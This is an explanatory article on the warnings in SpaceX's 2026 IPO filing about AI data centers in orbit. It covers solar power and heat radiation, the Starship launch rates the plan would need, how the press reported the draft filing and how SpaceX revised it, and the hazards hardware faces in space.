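# What SpaceX's IPO filing warned about AI data centers in orbit

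## The plan for data centers in orbit and the filing that described it

SpaceX is an American company that builds rockets and runs the Starlink satellite internet service. Since February 2026, it has also developed artificial intelligence (AI). Elon Musk founded the company in 2002 and still controls it. In June 2026 it sold shares to the public for the first time, in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. SpaceX told investors that some of its growth was to come from data centers in orbit, which would be satellites that carry AI processors, run on sunlight and radiate their heat into space. It described this plan at length in the registration statement that US law requires before such a sale, and warned there that the plan might never become commercially viable.

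Other companies have had the idea too. In November 2025, Starcloud, a startup in Redmond, Washington, launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a processor common in data centers on the ground, and trained a language model on it. Google has a similar research project. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a revised version of its filing, SpaceX called itself the only company capable of building "orbital AI compute" (its name for the scheme) at scale. It based this claim on already launching most of the mass the world sends to orbit and operating about 9,600 Starlink satellites.

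### Why put a data center in orbit

A data center is a building full of computers. In an AI data center, most of them are specialized processors that do the arithmetic of neural networks. They do this for training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until the model performs well. They also do it for inference, which is running the finished model each time somebody asks it a question or gives it a task. The processors turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the operator has to remove with air or water.

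Data centers are usually measured by the power they draw. One gigawatt of compute means hardware that draws a billion watts, about what a large nuclear reactor produces. The first cluster at Colossus, SpaceX's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, has roughly 100,000 H100 processors and draws about 130 megawatts. Colossus and its sister site, Colossus II, together have about one gigawatt of compute.

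Power on this scale takes longer to arrange than processors do. SpaceX said the industry normally takes about two years to bring a new 100-megawatt data center online because of long waits for power contracts, grid connections and permits. By its figures, American electricity generation grew by only 0.1% a year between 2008 and 2023 and by less than 3% a year from 2023 to 2025, while China's grew about twice as fast in those last two years. The company also described a shortage, citing unnamed industry sources who put demand for computing in the United States in 2025 at 62 gigawatts and "power generation" at 49 gigawatts. American power plants generate roughly ten times that much in total, so the 49 gigawatts must be only the supply available to data centers.

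SpaceX has also shown that a builder can get around the grid on Earth. It brought the first Colossus cluster online in 122 days, inside the shell of an existing factory, and credits its speed partly to generating power on site. The argument for orbit is therefore a long-term one. If demand for computing keeps growing, SpaceX expects the cost and availability of energy on Earth to force a move to space.

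What orbit offers is steady sunlight. A solar array there can generate more than five times as much energy per unit of area as one on the ground, according to SpaceX, because it has no atmosphere above it, can always face the Sun and, in the right orbit, has almost no night. The operator needs no grid connection and no land for the computers. (It does need permits, of a different kind.)

### How an AI compute satellite would work

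SpaceX calls each unit of the system an AI compute satellite. It plans to put the satellites in a "dawn-dusk" Sun-synchronous orbit, where they would follow the line between day and night and stay in sunlight almost all the time. A Sun-synchronous orbit passes close to the poles, and its plane turns slowly through the year to keep a fixed angle to the Sun.

SpaceX expects its early satellites to provide 100 kilowatts of compute power. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter. If the solar cells convert a quarter of that into electricity, each square meter yields 340 watts, so 100 kilowatts requires about 290 square meters, slightly more than the area of a tennis court. SpaceX plans to develop the satellites from the V3, its next Starlink model, starting with about five times the V3's solar output. It would replace the communications chips with AI processors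 and remove much of the antenna and radio equipment.

The processors turn the electricity into heat, and here the design departs most from a data center on Earth. In a vacuum there is no air or water to carry heat off, so a satellite can lose it only as infrared radiation. The power that a surface radiates follows the Stefan-Boltzmann law:

P = εσAT⁴

Here A is the area of the surface, T is its absolute temperature, ε (the emissivity) is a number between 0 and 1 for how well the material radiates, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. A panel at 60 °C with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates about 630 watts per square meter. Getting rid of 100 kilowatts therefore takes about 160 square meters of radiating surface, or a panel half that size that radiates from both faces. The actual area would be larger, because the panel also absorbs heat from the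 Sun and the Earth. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a hotter radiator can be much smaller, but then the chips have to run hotter too.

SpaceX plans to move the heat from the chips to the radiators with vapor chambers and active cooling loops. It would turn each satellite so the solar arrays face the Sun while the radiators face cold, dark space. Arrays and radiators this large require a big spacecraft. Szondy (2026) reported in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* that the satellites SpaceX now has permission to launch measure 70 to 75 meters.

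Even so, one satellite is a small computer by industry standards. At Colossus's ratio of power to processors, 100 kilowatts would run about 77 H100s. The satellites have to work together to act as a data center. SpaceX intends to connect them with lasers, which carry data between satellites as cables do in a building. Its Starlink network already had more than 23,000 such lasers in orbit by March 31, 2026.

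Starlink would also carry results back to Earth. If someone in Kenya asked a chatbot a question, it would go up to a Starlink satellite and pass by laser to an AI compute satellite, where processors would run the model. The answer would return through the Starlink network to a ground station or the user's own dish. SpaceX named inference as an example of the work it has in mind. That seems a sensible place to start, since a question and its answer contain little data relative to the computing needed to produce the answer. Training a large model is harder to spread over many spacecraft because thousands of processors have to exchange results constantly.

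### The size of the plan

SpaceX expects to begin deploying the satellites "as early as 2028". Days before the IPO, Musk showed the first detailed design of a prototype called the AI1, according to Scientific American's *SpaceX's targeted $1.75-trillion valuation rests on engineering that hasn't happened yet*.

The long-term goal is to launch 100 gigawatts of compute every year. That is a hundred times the combined capacity of Colossus and Colossus II, added annually. The mass follows from SpaceX's design target of 100 kilowatts of compute per metric ton of satellite:

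100 gigawatts ÷ 100 kilowatts per ton = 1,000,000 tons a year

To launch a million tons a year, SpaceX is counting on Starship, a very large rocket still in development, whose two stages it intends to recover and reuse. At the current design figure of 100 tons a flight, that would take 10,000 launches a year, or about 27 a day. Later versions might carry 200 tons, which would halve the number of launches. In 2025, all of SpaceX's rockets together put a little over 2,200 tons into orbit, more than 80% of the world's total. The goal is about 450 times as much. Starship had reached orbit twice by December 1, 2026, according to *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit* (Canales, 2026), a briefing by a former employee of the satellite company Viasat.

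SpaceX wrote that it believed it could succeed at "significantly more modest volumes" than 100 gigawatts a year, and that ten gigawatts a year would already make a "commercially attractive" business. On the same assumptions, ten gigawatts would still mean launching 100,000 tons on 1,000 Starship flights a year. The company wrote that the timeline for reaching the full rate "may be difficult or impossible to determine".

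SpaceX's filing gives two different figures for the number of satellites. Its risk section describes constellations "potentially numbering up to one million satellites", the number that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of satellite communications, authorized in November 2026 under the name Starmind. Elsewhere the filing says "potentially millions". One million satellites of 100 kilowatts each add up to 100 gigawatts, so at its goal rate SpaceX would fill the entire constellation in a single year. A million will not be enough unless the satellites become far more powerful than the early ones, as SpaceX says it intends.

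### The filing and the sale

In the United States, a company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the stock markets. Most American companies going public use Form S-1, and people usually call the whole document "the S-1". SEC staff review it and can ask for changes, but they do not judge whether the shares are worth buying. The company may not sell any shares until the statement takes effect.

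The events that led to SpaceX's IPO began on February 2, 2026, when the company acquired xAI, Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models and had built the Memphis data centers. The acquisition brought the rockets and the demand for computing under one owner. Eight weeks later, SpaceX sent the SEC a confidential draft of its S-1, which the agency reviews before the public can see it. The cover of this first draft, SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated March 30 and states that the contents are "strictly confidential". The press reported the submission on April 1. Reuters published an excerpt from the draft on April 21, and the technology site Futurism published an article about it the next day.

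SpaceX publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on May 20. Most of it is a prospectus, the part that goes to investors. A prospectus makes the company's case for itself by describing its history, markets and plans, but it must also tell buyers what could go wrong. It does this mainly in the risk factors, which are statements of things that could make the investment lose value. Each one opens with a sentence naming the danger and then explains how it could come about. The risk factors fill 38 pages of the public S-1 and range from problems any employer might list, such as the difficulty of hiring engineers, to some that hardly any other company could have, such as the effect of space on AI hardware. SpaceX introduced them by warning that if any of them happened, buyers could lose "part or all" of their investment. Companies include risk factors because the rules require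 them and because a clear warning can help them in court later.

SpaceX's preliminary prospectus of May 20 left the price and the number of shares blank. The company amended the S-1 on June 1 without filling in the blanks, and again on June 3. The June 3 version, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), listed 555,555,555 shares at an expected price of $135 each. The company confirmed that price on June 11 in SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), and trading began on the Nasdaq on June 12. The banks that managed the sale used their option to buy another 83 million shares. The offering had raised about $85.7 billion when it closed on June 15, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

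The buyers were investing partly in a working business. In 2025 SpaceX's launch division took in $4.1 billion and had an operating loss of $657 million, after spending $3.0 billion to develop Starship. Starlink and its related services took in $11.4 billion and made an operating profit of $4.4 billion.

Investors in SpaceX's IPO were also buying into a plan for data centers in orbit, though none of the satellites existed yet. They had two accounts of the plan to go by, both from inside the company. Musk, who runs SpaceX and would hold about 82% of the votes after the sale, had called the idea a "no-brainer", while the company's filing warned that it might never make money. How much of that warning is routine legal language, and how much describes obstacles that could stop the plan?

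## How the warning was worded, reported and revised

For a month before SpaceX filed publicly, people could judge the seriousness of its warning about orbital AI compute only from a few lines Reuters had quoted from the confidential draft.

### The excerpt Reuters published

On April 21, Reuters quoted three passages from the draft in *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). In the central one, SpaceX wrote that its initiatives for orbital AI compute, and for industry in orbit, on the Moon and on other planets, were "in early stages", involved "unproven technologies" and "may not achieve commercial viability". The other two covered possible equipment failure in the harsh environment of space and the company's dependence on Starship. SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

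The March draft has since become public, so anyone can check the quotations against it. Reuters reproduced the central warning word for word. It took the passage on the space environment from a longer sentence about nearly everything SpaceX flies, which said that the company's satellites and rockets already operate in those conditions and that orbital AI compute will too. Reuters applied the words to the data centers alone, which made a general warning look specific. Its Starship quotation made that warning look more general than it was, because it ended just before SpaceX's list of what a delay would hold up, which includes orbital AI compute by name.

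All three passages appear in the draft's summary of risk factors, a two-page list with about one sentence per risk. Readers in April therefore saw short versions of the warnings but not the explanations SpaceX gave later in the draft.

Other outlets had even less information. Gizmodo reported in *Trillion-Dollar Flip-Flop?* that it had been unable to view the document or verify its contents. It compared the excerpt with SpaceX's January application to the FCC for up to a million satellites, and added that scientists, satellite experts and competitors doubted that current technology was good enough. It also noted that S-1s are normally cautious in tone.

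Futurism's article, *SpaceX Admits AI Data Centers in Space May Be a Really Terrible Idea*, went further than the excerpt. Tangermann wrote that SpaceX had acknowledged that AI chips may wear out much faster in space. The passages Reuters quoted don't mention wear, and the closest is a warning that equipment could "malfunction or fail". Tangermann also concluded that the company's engineers were having trouble ignoring the open questions about feasibility. But the excerpt doesn't identify its writers, and lawyers usually do much of the drafting of risk factors.

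A small difference in wording shows that Gizmodo and Futurism relied on Reuters. The March draft refers to Starship's "capabilities thereafter", but Reuters printed "capabilities thereof", as did Gizmodo and Futurism.

The Next Web's headline, *SpaceX's IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*, overstated the warning, which was about commercial viability. The satellites could run AI models well and still lose money. Gizmodo's headline, that they might never make money, was closer to the filing's text.

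In May the American Federation of Teachers, a labor union, wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, about the IPO. AFT (2026) argued that the reported valuation depended on milestones that "may never be met", and cited the Reuters article on the excerpt in a footnote.

### The full warning in the March draft

In the March draft, SpaceX warned about the prospects of orbital AI compute in three places. Near the front, under "Our Challenges", it wrote that the project was in one of "various early stages of conception, design, and development", and that many of its new products "may ultimately be unsuccessful". The sentence that Reuters quoted appeared a few pages later, in the summary of risk factors, which SEC rules require when the risk factors run to more than 15 pages. It appeared again as the heading of a full risk factor, where SpaceX explained how the plan could fail.

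SpaceX described many of the technologies involved as "novel and untested" and wrote that it might discover some problems only during development and testing. It expected to spend heavily for years before its AI products, computing infrastructure and space ventures made a profit, "which may never occur".

The rest of the warning is about conditions on Earth. SpaceX wrote that the viability of orbital AI compute depends in part on solar energy costing less than energy on the ground. If an advance in nuclear power, for example, made electricity much cheaper or easier to obtain, the satellites could work as designed and still have little advantage. SpaceX also warned that demand for AI might grow more slowly than expected, in which case existing data centers on the ground might be enough, even if the satellites had proved commercially viable.

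Better engineering would not remove either of these risks. The case for orbital data centers is that demand for computing will outgrow the energy available on Earth, and SpaceX named the two ways that prediction could be wrong. Investors could lose money on the plan even if the company's rockets and satellites work as intended.

In the same risk factor, SpaceX warned that it had not yet attempted to refuel a Starship in orbit. Starship needs refueling for trips to the Moon, Mars and other destinations beyond geostationary orbit, which is about 36,000 kilometers up. AI compute satellites would fly far lower, so launching them would not depend on refueling.

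In a separate risk factor, SpaceX warned that the market for orbital AI compute does not exist today and may not develop as it expects. This objection seems weaker than the ones about energy and demand, because chatbot users have little reason to care where the processors are. SpaceX put the market for AI infrastructure at $2.4 trillion, an estimate based partly on projected demand for data centers in general. If computing became cheaper in orbit than on the ground, SpaceX would be selling into that market.

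SpaceX also warned that, to achieve its goals for orbital compute, it might launch its own payloads ahead of additional work for the US government or other customers. It said this could limit the growth of its launch revenue and lead to lawsuits.

Some of the warning is plainly standard language. In 11 of the 24 entries in its summary of risk factors, SpaceX used the same wording to say that the danger could harm its "business, financial condition, results of operations, and future prospects". Those dangers ranged from failed launches to a weak world economy. The passages on nuclear power and AI demand are more informative because they name developments that investors can follow and that affect this plan in particular. But SpaceX gave no probabilities, so "may not achieve commercial viability" would be true whether the chance of failure were 5% or 95%.

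The March draft also contained the company's case for the plan, which readers of the April articles could not see. SpaceX called orbital AI compute "an incredibly difficult technical challenge" that only it could solve at scale in the near term, and said it had "already solved the hardest part" through its work on Starlink. SpaceX therefore presented the project's difficulty both as a risk and as a reason to expect little competition.

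### What SpaceX changed

SpaceX sent the SEC a second confidential draft on May 7. By then it had replaced the sentence that the press had been quoting, almost two weeks before the public could read any version of the filing. The main changes for orbital AI compute were these:

| Part of the filing | March 30 draft | May 7 draft |
|---|---|---|
| "Our Challenges": state of the technology | In "various early stages of conception, design, and development" | Phrase removed; now "unproven technologies or technologies that do not exist" |
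| "Our Challenges": chance of failure | Many products "may ultimately be unsuccessful" | Same, plus "may not achieve commercial viability" |
| "Our Challenges": timing | Growth strategy may take longer than expected | Same, plus a timeline for 100 gigawatts a year that "may be difficult or impossible to determine" |
| Summary of risk factors: projects covered | Orbital AI compute; industry in orbit, on the Moon and on other planets | Orbital AI compute "at scale"; AI chip-making at scale; a lunar economy; human augmentation; transport to the Moon and Mars |
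| Summary of risk factors: state of the technology | "In early stages", with "unproven technologies" | "Early stages" removed; adds technologies that do not exist "or may require significant advancement" |
| Summary of risk factors: place in the list | 21st of 24 | 21st of 24 |

The commercial-viability warning now appeared in "Our Challenges", the company's account of what could hold back its strategy, as well as in the list of risks. It also covered more projects, though not all of them were new to the filing. SpaceX had already mentioned human augmentation in March, both in "Our Challenges" and in the full risk factor, and in May moved it up into the one-sentence summary. Chip-making was new to this warning, although the March draft had described Terafab, the chip project SpaceX announced with Tesla that month, as a strength.

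In the new version, SpaceX listed five projects and wrote that they involved technical complexity, unproven technologies "or technologies that do not exist". It did not say which description went with which project, so it is hard to say how far the last one applies to data centers in orbit. A lunar economy and passenger transport to Mars would need a great deal that nobody has built. Starcloud launched a satellite with an AI processor in 2025, but nobody has built a network of such satellites with the capacity of a large data center. SpaceX also added "at scale" after "orbital AI compute", which directs the warning at that kind of network rather than at small demonstrations.

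The new sentence about timing is easier to interpret, because SpaceX explicitly applied it to its goal of launching 100 gigawatts of compute a year and to the launch rate that goal would require. It goes beyond the usual caution that a project may run late, because this goal has no date. SpaceX's 2028 date applies only to the first satellites.

SpaceX toned down some of its claims in the same revision. In March it wrote that it had accomplished "all the key technical challenges" of turning Starlink satellites into AI compute satellites, but in May it dropped the word "all". It also changed its expectation of "the lowest cost per token" to a "meaningfully lower" cost. A token is a small piece of text or images that a model processes. To explain how it would lower this cost, SpaceX added that the cost depends on the model, the computing hardware and the energy. It said solar power in orbit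 would make the energy cost very small, and its own chips would in time reduce the hardware cost.

These edits made the pitch more careful without changing its substance. SpaceX still said that data centers in orbit could eventually cost less than those on the ground, and that it is the only company that can build them at scale. The second claim appears in a list of milestones, after achievements such as the first reflight of an orbital-class booster, and is the only entry without a year.

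SpaceX also gave more detail about its sources in the revision. In March it listed the World Economic Forum as a source of industry data, without details. In May it identified the item as a January 2026 article on data centers in space by Philip Johnston, the chief executive of Starcloud, and it kept this entry in the June 1 amendment. Starcloud's business is putting data centers in orbit, so Johnston has a commercial interest in the subject. The list does not match sources to particular figures, so readers cannot tell how much SpaceX took from the article.

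The broader warning remained in the public filing. In the June 1 amendment, it still covered chip-making and human augmentation and included the phrase "technologies that do not exist".

### The SEC staff's comments

The National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO About to Launch Into Orbit* (2026), published two days before trading began, compared the March draft with the public S-1. It listed SEC review, second thoughts by management and wider scrutiny of the offering as possible causes of the revisions. It cautioned that investors could not know which changes came from SEC staff until the agency released its letters.

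The SEC did so on July 13, a month after the IPO. Usvyatsky and McKenna (2026), in *Post-mortem*, reported that the staff's first letter, sent on April 24, had 56 comments. In a sample of 50 recent IPOs studied by the accounting firm Deloitte, the average first letter had 22 comments and the longest had 45. Very large or unusual companies have sometimes received more. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had 55 in its first letter, and the Chinese retailer Alibaba had 86 in 2014. The SpaceX review took four rounds of comments, which is normal.

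The first letter reached SpaceX 13 days before the May 7 draft, so the staff could have prompted the new wording on orbital compute, but the timing alone does not establish that they did. In May, before the letters came out, Usvyatsky and McKenna had compared the drafts to work out what the staff had probably asked about. When they checked their inferences against the letters, they found matching comments on how SpaceX counted monthly users, risk factors, shareholders' rights, the useful lives of equipment and tax. "Risk factors" could include the commercial-viability warning, but it could just as well refer to the other dangers SpaceX described, so the list does not show that the staff asked for the revised warning.

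## Dependence on Starship

SpaceX placed the commercial-viability warning 21st of the 24 entries in its summary of risks, but its first full risk factor is about the Starship rocket. The company warned that any failure or delay in developing Starship "at scale", or in launching and reusing it often enough, would delay or limit its growth strategy. It said this would hold up the next generation of Starlink satellites, a worldwide satellite service for mobile phones, and orbital AI compute.

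SpaceX's existing rockets cannot replace Starship for this work. Falcon 9, which makes nearly all of the company's launches, cannot deploy the V3 Starlink satellite, from which SpaceX plans to develop its AI compute satellites. Falcon 9 would also be too small. If everything SpaceX put into orbit in 2025 had been AI satellites built to the company's design target, they would have supplied 221 megawatts, less than a quarter of the capacity of Colossus and Colossus II.

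### From reusability to mass in orbit

Starship has two stages. The first is a booster called Super Heavy, whose 33 Raptor engines lift the vehicle through the thick part of the atmosphere. The second stage, which SpaceX also calls Starship or "the ship", has six Raptors and carries the payload into orbit. After the flight, each stage is supposed to return to the launch tower, which catches it with a pair of mechanical arms. Full reusability means recovering both stages and flying them again.

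The effect on cost is easiest to see in a simplified formula:

cost per launch = B/n + R + P + F/N

The cost of a rocket launch includes propellant, inspection and repair between flights, a share of the cost of building the rocket, and a share of the yearly cost of launch sites and staff. If a rocket flies only once, the whole construction cost falls on a single payload. Reuse spreads that cost over more flights, but the saving disappears if inspection and repair are expensive. NASA's Space Shuttle orbiters were reused for three decades, yet they needed months of work between flights and never became cheap to fly.

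Fast turnaround matters for the same reason, and also because it determines how much a fleet can lift. A hundred ships can make ten launches a day if each needs ten days between launches, but only two if each needs fifty. More launches also spread the fixed costs more thinly. Starship has to be reusable for launches to be cheap, and quickly reusable to launch often enough to put much mass in orbit.

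Launch is only one part of what computing in orbit would cost. SpaceX aims to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99%, from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram to $185 or less. In SpaceX's (2026) transcript of its August 4 earnings call, chief financial officer Bret Johnsen gave the aim as launch costs ten times lower than Falcon 9's, but did not specify whether he meant per launch or per kilogram.

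### What SpaceX conceded

In the filing's first risk factor, SpaceX wrote that "AI compute satellites at scale need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling." If Starship fell short of full reusability, or took too long between flights, SpaceX expected that the rocket could still support the next generation of Starlink, the mobile service, its first lunar objectives and "early AI compute satellite deployments", but more slowly and at higher cost.

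A Starship that SpaceX could only partly reuse would therefore still be useful, but it would make Starlink's expansion more expensive and would probably limit orbital data centers to a small program. The Space Review's *Starships are meant to eventually fly* (2026) highlighted the same sentence days after the public filing and noted that SpaceX had not yet recovered an upper stage from any test flight.

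This concession is more useful to an investor than "may not achieve commercial viability" because it names a condition, full reusability, that anyone can check by watching the launches. It is still vague, since SpaceX did not say how many satellites count as "at scale" and a project can make some money without being "economically compelling". SpaceX also described full reusability only as a requirement, and did not write that it would be enough to make the satellites pay for themselves.

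If SpaceX recovered every booster but lost every ship, it would use up 1,000 ships and 6,000 Raptor engines a year at ten gigawatts a year, the level it called "commercially attractive". At 100 gigawatts, it would have to build 27 ships a day.

### The launch arithmetic

The table sets the full goal of 100 gigawatts a year beside what SpaceX did in 2025.

| | SpaceX in 2025 | Goal, at 100 tons a launch | Goal, at 200 tons a launch |
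|---|---|---|---|
| Mass to orbit per year (tons) | 2,213 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Launches per year | 170 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Launches per day | About 0.5 | About 27 | About 14 |
| Average load (tons) | 13 | 100 | 200 |

Starship's capacity of 100 tons per launch would account for a factor of nearly eight in the 450-fold increase. The remaining factor of almost 60 would have to come from more frequent launches. If Starship flew 170 times a year, as SpaceX's rockets did in 2025, it could lift 17,000 tons, or 1.7 gigawatts of compute. That would be far more than any past year's total, but less than 2% of the goal.

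The annual mass SpaceX delivers to orbit grew by 40% in 2024 and 30% in 2025. At 30% a year, it would take about 23 years to reach a million tons. In the first half of 2026, the company launched 78 times and delivered 1,041 tons, a little under half the 2025 total, so further growth will probably have to come from Starship.

With 27 launches a day and ten days between flights of the same ship, SpaceX would need a fleet of about 270 ships. The most-used Falcon 9 booster had reflown 34 times by March 2026. If ships lasted equally long, the company would have to build nearly 300 every year to replace those that wore out.

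Even 10,000 launches may be too few. SpaceX gives Starship's payload as 100 tons to "Earth's orbit" without naming an orbit. A rocket launched east gets a push from the Earth's rotation, but one headed for a near-polar Sun-synchronous orbit does not, so it carries less. Each site would also have to fit its launches into two short periods a day, roughly at dawn and at dusk, because a rocket can enter a dawn-dusk orbit efficiently only when the Earth's rotation brings its launch site under the plane of that orbit.

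Musk's statements about launch cadence have been more optimistic than the risk factor. In February he predicted that Starship would launch every hour in three years, according to *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Will Launch Starship 'Every Hour' In Three Years* (Shaikh, 2026). That would be 8,760 launches a year, so SpaceX would still need a version that carried more than 100 tons to deliver a million tons a year. On the August call, Musk said he expected to deliver "well over 1 million tons" a year, and probably ten million eventually. He did not see the number of launches as a bottleneck, according to Space.com's report on the call, *SpaceX wants to launch next Starship this month and catch it too*.

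### The obstacles SpaceX named

SpaceX listed the problems it would have to solve to reach its target launch rate, beginning with the vehicle. The ship needs a heat shield that can withstand "repeated high-velocity reentries". It returns from orbit at more than seven kilometers per second, making the air in front of it hot enough to melt steel. To fly 27 times a day, SpaceX needs shields that survive many reentries with little repair in between.

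The engines also have to last. Each launch uses 39 Raptors, so 10,000 launches a year would mean more than 1,000 engine flights a day. SpaceX listed building enough engines and refurbishing them quickly as challenges.

SpaceX wrote that it also needs more land and "high-rate launch sites" in several locations. If each pad launched three times a day, the full goal would require nine pads in constant use. In August, Johnsen said SpaceX was making progress toward activating several pads at Starbase, its site in South Texas, and at Cape Canaveral in Florida, and was building large assembly buildings called Gigabays. In early December, Lausson (2026) reported in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours* that a Super Heavy was headed for Florida. SpaceX plans for both stages to return to the launch tower, so a bad landing could also put a pad out of service. The company warned that losing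 pads for a long period could keep it from meeting its goals.

Propellant is another limit. A Starship takes on roughly 5,000 tons of liquid methane and liquid oxygen, so 10,000 launches a year would use about 50 million tons. SpaceX plans to build plants next to its launch sites to extract liquid oxygen from chilled air and to liquefy methane. This takes a great deal of electricity, and SpaceX listed "securing sufficient power" as another challenge. The case for orbital data centers rests on a shortage of power on Earth, and making the propellant to launch them would add to the demand.

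SpaceX also lists the challenge of keeping the public and regulators tolerant of failures while Starship moves from test flights to frequent service. Falcon rockets succeed on more than 99% of their missions, an excellent record at 170 launches a year. At 10,000 launches a year, a 1% failure rate would mean 100 lost missions, or about two a week. Each failure could destroy 100 tons of satellites, which SpaceX does not usually insure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, can also require an investigation before the rocket flies again.

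### Starship's flights since the filing

When SpaceX published its S-1 on May 20, it had spent about $15 billion on Starship, and the rocket had flown 11 times without reaching orbit. The company tried to launch the 12th flight the next day, but a pin on the launch tower failed to retract. The rocket flew on May 22, three weeks before SpaceX's shares began trading.

Flight 12 was the first test of Starship V3, the version SpaceX intends to put into service, with mixed results. According to The Space Review, one of the booster's 33 engines shut down about 100 seconds after liftoff. More failed when the booster tried to turn back toward the coast, and it was falling at nearly 1,500 kilometers per hour just before it hit the Gulf of Mexico. The ship lost one of its six engines but made up for it by firing the other five for about a minute longer. It released 20 mock Starlink satellites on a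 path that fell short of orbit, skipped a planned engine restart, and came down under control in the Indian Ocean. The Space Review judged that SpaceX might need at least one more flight of this kind before trying for orbit, and SpaceX has since made another.

| Flight | Launched (2026) | Ship | Booster | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | May 22 | Short of orbit; splashdown | Lost after engine failures | 20 mock satellites and two camera craft |
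| 13 | July 24 | Short of orbit | Not recovered | V3 Starlink satellites, for a brief test |
| 14 | September 28 | First to reach orbit | Not recovered | 26 V3 Starlink satellites |
| 15 | November 13 | Reached orbit; caught by the tower | Catch called off; came down at sea | 26 V3 Starlink satellites |

*SpaceX races toward Musk's $1 trillion dream* (Condon, 2026) covered the company's first quarterly results, less than two weeks after Flight 13. On the August call, Gwynne Shotwell of SpaceX said that the company had connected every satellite through every laser link on that flight, a useful check for AI satellites that would have to work together by laser.

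Flight 14 was Starship's first attempt to circle the Earth. *Starship lifts off from South Texas on first attempt to circle Earth* (Kite, 2026) reported that the rocket was to orbit six times with 26 V3 satellites aboard. It reached orbit and released the satellites, according to *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (Xinhua, 2026).

In the filing, SpaceX said it expected Starship to begin delivering payloads to orbit and deploying V3 satellites in the second half of 2026. Starship did both with three months left in the year. However, the loads were well below capacity, since 26 satellites is less than half of the up to 60 V3 satellites that SpaceX expects a single Starship to carry.

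On Flight 15, SpaceX tried to recover both stages for the first time. The tower at Starbase caught the ship on November 14 after about 22 and a half hours in space, but SpaceX lost the booster. Cosmic Log's *Starship soars, but SpaceX misses out on booster catch* (2026) attributed the cancelled booster catch to safety concerns, and EconoTimes' *SpaceX Catches Starship as Flight 15 Booster Diverts Offshore* (2026) reported SpaceX's explanation that low fuel had ended the return burn early. *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* (Dinner, 2026) described a controlled splashdown, while Inquisitr's *SpaceX catches Starship from space for the first time* (2026) reported that the booster exploded over the Gulf.

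The catch was a major step, because no Falcon rocket has ever brought a ship back from orbit in one piece. SpaceX officials said it demonstrated full reusability, according to Inquisitr, but that overstates the result. As of early December, SpaceX had not flown any ship twice or recovered a V3 booster, though it had recovered three boosters of the first Super Heavy version and reused two of them, as Dinner noted. The condition in the filing is still unmet, and SpaceX has barely tested the second half of it, rapid turnaround.

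Starship flights are coming closer together. SpaceX waited 66 days between Flights 13 and 14, then 46 days before Flight 15. Lausson reported that it was aiming to launch Flight 16 on December 16 at the earliest, 33 days after Flight 15, which would be the shortest gap so far. One launch every 33 days is 11 a year, and the full goal would need about 900 times as many.

### How far the Falcon 9 record carries over

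SpaceX answers doubts about Starship by pointing to its past success in landing and reusing rockets, something it says "many deemed impossible". It first launched Falcon 9 in 2010, landed a booster in 2015 and reflew one in 2017. By March 2026, used boosters had flown on more than 540 of its roughly 650 orbital launches.

The filing makes a similar argument from Starlink. Other companies had long wanted to provide internet service from low orbit, but launching enough satellites cost too much. SpaceX launched its first Starlink satellites in 2019 and had the largest constellation in low orbit within three years. Cheaper launches had made a new business possible, and the company expects Starship to do the same for data centers.

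Part of SpaceX's experience with Falcon 9 carries over to Starship. The company knows how to land and refurbish boosters and run a high-volume launch business, and no competitor has comparable experience. It also has its own cargo. Starlink gave SpaceX a reason to fly Falcon 9 far more often than outside customers would have, and AI satellites could do the same for Starship.

Falcon 9's record is much weaker evidence about reusing the ship, Starship's upper stage. Falcon 9 reuses only its first stage and discards its upper stage on every launch, which is the kind of partial reusability that SpaceX says would not be enough. A Falcon booster separates at around two kilometers per second. A ship returning from orbit is moving almost four times as fast and has to shed about 15 times as much energy per kilogram, most of it as heat.

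Falcon's low price is also not good evidence of how much reuse can save. SpaceX cited a NASA figure of $2,700 per kilogram for the first version of Falcon 9, about 85% below the historical average. That version flew in 2010, five years before the company landed a booster, so reuse did not contribute to the reduction.

In the risk factor, SpaceX wrote that its rocket programs have "historically required substantial time and resources" to become commercially viable and that Starship "may face similar or greater challenges". Falcon 9 took seven years from its first launch to its first reused booster, and SpaceX needed another six to reach 98 launches a year, in 2023. Starship, which first flew in 2023, has moved faster so far, and SpaceX's experience may well help it keep that up. But if SpaceX reflies a ship in 2027 and then increases launches as quickly as it did with Falcon, it will reach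 about 100 Starship flights a year in 2033. Carrying 100 tons each, those flights could deliver one gigawatt of compute, 1% of the annual goal.

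## Hardware that must survive in space without repair

Even if Starship works as planned, the satellites it carries will have to run for years with nobody there to maintain them. In a separate risk factor, SpaceX listed the vibration and noise of launch, "wide-ranging thermal cycles", radiation, micrometeoroids and orbital debris, and warned that testing cannot fully reproduce any of them. It also described the effects of solar storms, and said that nobody could easily repair or upgrade an AI compute satellite after launch and that the satellites would wear out sooner than the computers inside them.

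Most of these hazards affect every satellite, and SpaceX operates more satellites than anyone else. But AI server racks are unfamiliar cargo, because engineers normally design them to stand still in a cooled room with technicians nearby.

### Vibration, temperature and impacts

A rocket's engines shake everything aboard, and their noise alone can damage light structures. A computer's weak points are its joints. Thousands of tiny balls of solder connect a large processor to its board, and a crack in one of them can cut off a signal or cause a fault that comes and goes. Connectors can work loose, and coolant lines can start to leak.

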